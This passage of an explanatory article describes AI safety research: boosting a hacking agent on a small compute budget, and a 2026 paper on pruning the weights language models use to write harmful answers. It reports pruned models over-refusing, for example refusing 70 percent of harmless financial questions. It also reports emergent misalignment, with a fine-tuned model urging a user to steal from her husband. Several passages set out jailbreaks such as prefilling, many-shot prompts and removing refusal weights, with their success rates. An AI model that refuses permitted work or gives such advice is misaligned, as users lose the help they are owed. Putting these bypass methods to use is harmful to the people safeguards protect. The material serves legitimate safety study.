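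To test how much a small budget could improve the agent, the researchers limited themselves to eight hours of computing, costing less than $36, on one H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI work. The agent's initial success rate on a set of hacking exercises was 58 percent. They raised it to more than 81 percent, a relative improvement of more than 40 percent.

Part of the gain comes from extra attempts, since the starting figure is for a single attempt and the largest improvements came in a setting that allowed several at each exercise. Repeated attempts are realistic for an attacker working on a copied file but less so for one facing a login page that locks after a few failures, and Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two situations separately. The test set was small, with 36 exercises from a competition for high school students, and the agent used an open-weight model from 2024. The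 exact percentage is unlikely to apply to current agents, but the case for measuring improvement under a stated budget does not depend on that figure.

Other researchers took a similar approach in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which cites the durability paper. They used fine-tuning with a substantial computing budget to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make a model.

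## 2026: how models produce harmful answers, and Wei's present position

The durability paper found that knowledge a safeguard was supposed to remove could return after a little unrelated training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined the weights that turn such knowledge into harmful answers. It reported that models rely heavily on a tiny share of their weights to write these answers, and that removing those weights only slightly reduces the models' ordinary abilities.

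Hadas Orgad of Harvard University's Kempner Institute led the study, and Wei was the second author. Their co-authors were Henderson and researchers from Harvard, the AI company Cohere and the Technion in Israel. The team posted the paper in April 2026 and revised it in August, adding tests and narrowing some of its claims.

### Reversing the 2024 method

In 2024 Wei and colleagues removed the weights that help a model refuse, which amounts to an attack, whereas Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that help it comply. In the fraud example, a jailbreak that forces the answer to begin with "Sure" usually gets the five steps, because the model can still write them. A model without the weights for writing such steps might begin with "Sure" and then produce nothing useful. Removing those weights might therefore help defend models, although Orgad and colleagues use pruning to study models and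 do not offer it as a finished safeguard.

Both studies score each weight by its effect on the model's loss, a number that is low when the model finds a given answer probable. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the answer. A weight's score is its value multiplied by the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as the weight increases. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2. The score is −0.1, which predicts that setting the weight to zero will raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10 percent less probable. (A single real weight has a far smaller effect.)

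The 2024 method ignored whether a weight's score was positive or negative, so it could not distinguish weights that promote an answer from weights that suppress it. Orgad and colleagues used the sign to remove only weights that promote harmful answers, and again kept those that ordinary tasks need.

To calculate the scores, they needed harmful answers, which safety-trained models refuse to write. They pruned the refusal weights from a copy of each model, as Wei and colleagues had done in 2024, and had the copy answer 412 harmful requests.

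### What the removals did

The three main models were the chat versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, and of two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 14 billion and 32 billion. The team removed between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of the weights. The lower figure is about 40,000 of Llama's 8 billion.

They then tried to jailbreak the models with a separate set of requests about malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a program that gives 0 to a refusal and up to 1 to a harmful answer with specific, usable information. This is a better measure than the keyword search used in 2024, because it gives nonsense a low score.

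The August version covers eight jailbreaks, up from three in April. One, prefilling, supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In one prefilling test, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04 and the smaller Qwen model's from 0.17 to zero. Another attack translated the requests into nine languages and added a well-known English jailbreak prompt. Pruning lowered the average score on this attack by more than 99 percent in all three models.

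Other attacks worked better against the pruned models. One fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests. With 128 examples, pruning lowered Llama's score only from 0.46 to 0.27, and with 16 it didn't help at all. Both Qwen models stayed below 0.05. When the team removed the refusal weights and also used prefilling, the pruned Llama model scored 0.35, about half the unpruned model's 0.67. The larger pruned Qwen model still scored 0.46.

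The models' ordinary abilities declined modestly. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68 to 64 percent, and its average on six tests of reasoning and reading fell from 63 to 58 percent. The second drop erased about a fifth of Llama's margin over random guessing. The smaller Qwen model lost about four percentage points on each measure.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on which weights are removed. The next-highest-scoring weights also mattered, though less, so the selected set is not the only one involved. When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method, harmful ability also declined, which shows that the method does not automatically separate any given ability from the rest.

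### Few weights, spread widely

Weights that the team selected using only malware requests also mattered for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had first removed requests that fit both categories they were comparing, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped more with one another than with the weights for trivia questions. These results are the main evidence that models use some of the same weights for many kinds of harm.

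The parts of the model that produce harmful answers are small but spread through the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and this Llama model has 32. Pruning just five to seven neighbouring layers disabled refusals as thoroughly as pruning the whole model. The team found no similarly narrow band of layers for harmful answers. Matching the effect of pruning the whole model required pruning half of Llama's layers, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough.

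The study also revises the 2024 estimate of how many weights someone must remove to stop a model from refusing. Orgad and colleagues cut refusals to below 20 percent in Llama and the smaller Qwen model by removing weights that suppress harmful answers, and they removed roughly 2,600 times fewer weights than the 2024 method. They report that the weights the two methods select in Llama overlap by only 0.02 percent. But on the overlap measure they use elsewhere, two sets that differ this much in size could overlap by at most 0.04 percent, so the low figure does not show that the methods find different weights.

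### The effect of safety training

To test whether safety training creates this separation between harmful and ordinary ability, the team used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released copies from successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness from pruning that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

| Latest training stage | Prefilling | Prefilling, with refusal weights removed |
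|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 37.1% | not tested |
| Further training on text | 46.4% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | not tested |
| Imitating example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Learning to prefer better answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After the model had learned from example answers, pruning worked mainly by making it refuse more, so much of the benefit vanished when the team removed the refusal weights. After it had learned to prefer better answers, pruning also weakened the harmful answers themselves. The team says a more controlled experiment is needed to establish what caused the change.

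The result also depends on how much accuracy the models are allowed to lose. The April version allowed each model to lose 10 percent of its own accuracy, which is about 4.5 points for the last two OLMo stages. Under that limit, the figures in the right-hand column were 29.2, 36.6 and 29.3 percent, with almost no jump. Under looser limits, both versions show reductions of about 94 percent or more for the last two stages and about 40 percent for the stage before them. The separation is therefore real, but it requires a larger loss of accuracy than the table alone suggests.

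Safety training greatly increased the effect of pruning in Llama, from a 47.5 percent reduction in harmfulness in the base model to 92.2 percent in the chat model. It made little difference in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, where the reductions were 93.5 and 96.3 percent. The authors suggest that Qwen's early training data already included examples of refusals. Size also mattered, since the authors could not separate harmful from ordinary ability in a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model.

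### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues suspected that this happens because different kinds of bad behaviour share weights, so training one strengthens the others.

They tested this with collections of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice encouraging extreme sports. For each topic, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer another 1,000 questions. They used those answers to find the weights that promoted the bad advice, then removed these weights from the original model before fine-tuning it on the same 5,000 examples.

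Finally, they asked each model open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was harmful, coherent and unrelated to the training topic. After training on bad medical advice, the smaller Qwen model told a user fed up with their husband to steal from him to gain leverage. The version pruned before this training suggested couples therapy.

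Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment, and in most cases it worked about as well when the weights were identified using examples from a different topic. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the training topic, so the reduction was not due to a failure to learn that behaviour. Pruning also had some drawbacks, including a significant drop in the smaller Qwen model's coding ability when the weights were identified using the extreme sports examples.

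Another test showed a limit to this explanation. The team fine-tuned the models from the main experiment, which had lost the weights for answering harmful requests. Emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. Helping with a fraud on request and giving bad advice unprompted therefore seem to depend on largely different weights.

### Refusing too much, and learning again

The pruned models became too cautious. Llama's refusal rate on harmless financial questions rose from 2.3 to 70.1 percent. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the smaller one began with an apology in 73 percent of cases. The pruned Llama model's scores on general tests had barely changed, but a bank could hardly use it in a customer service chatbot.

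The models also began to refuse when the researchers asked them only to explain why a request was harmful. Prefilling bypassed these refusals and showed that much of the models' understanding remained. On a five-point scale, the quality of explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for the smaller Qwen model. Llama still recognised essentially all harmful requests, but it also labelled 32 percent of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2 percent. The authors describe detection as largely preserved, which is generous given the rise in false alarms.

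Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' ability to produce harmful answers. The authors argue that the AI judge StrongREJECT exaggerates this recovery, because some answers have the form of a harmful reply but lack its substance. Asked for a poem praising the Holocaust, a pruned and fine-tuned Llama model condemned it instead, yet scored 0.47, higher than the 0.36 given to the unpruned model's poem, which praised the genocide. A second AI judge, which rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious person, also found the pruned models less useful after fine-tuning.

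Even so, an attacker with a downloaded model could use far more than 30 examples, so this kind of pruning alone would be a weak defence for open-weight models. It might be more useful to a company that keeps its weights private, if the company could reduce the excessive refusals.

According to the August version, the weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. "Necessary" is a little strong, because models with these weights pruned still gave some harmful answers under the hardest attacks.

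### From "unified" to "shared"

The April title refers to a "distinct, unified mechanism", and the August title to one "shared across harm types". The revision kept the main finding but made more modest claims about it. In April the authors called the mechanism "localized", which fits poorly with their later search through the layers. They also presented a single account of harmful answers and emergent misalignment, whereas the later tests suggest that the two rely on largely separate weights. "Shared" is more accurate than "unified" because the evidence shows common weights within each problem but not one mechanism behind both.

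Conference websites still use the earlier wording of the paper's title. The ICML 2026 site lists it as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, and the site of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations lists it as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*. Neither listing shows whether the paper was in the main conference or a workshop.

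### Wei's position in 2026

The most recent evidence of Wei's position is the August 2026 version of Orgad and colleagues' paper, which lists him at Princeton University. This affiliation doesn't show whether he is still a student. His Princeton CITP profile, the latest university source that gives his status, described him as a doctoral student in November 2025.

Neither source mentions a completed doctorate or a later job, but that is not evidence against either. The profile omits Wei's 2025 work at Scale AI, so it is not a complete record of his positions.
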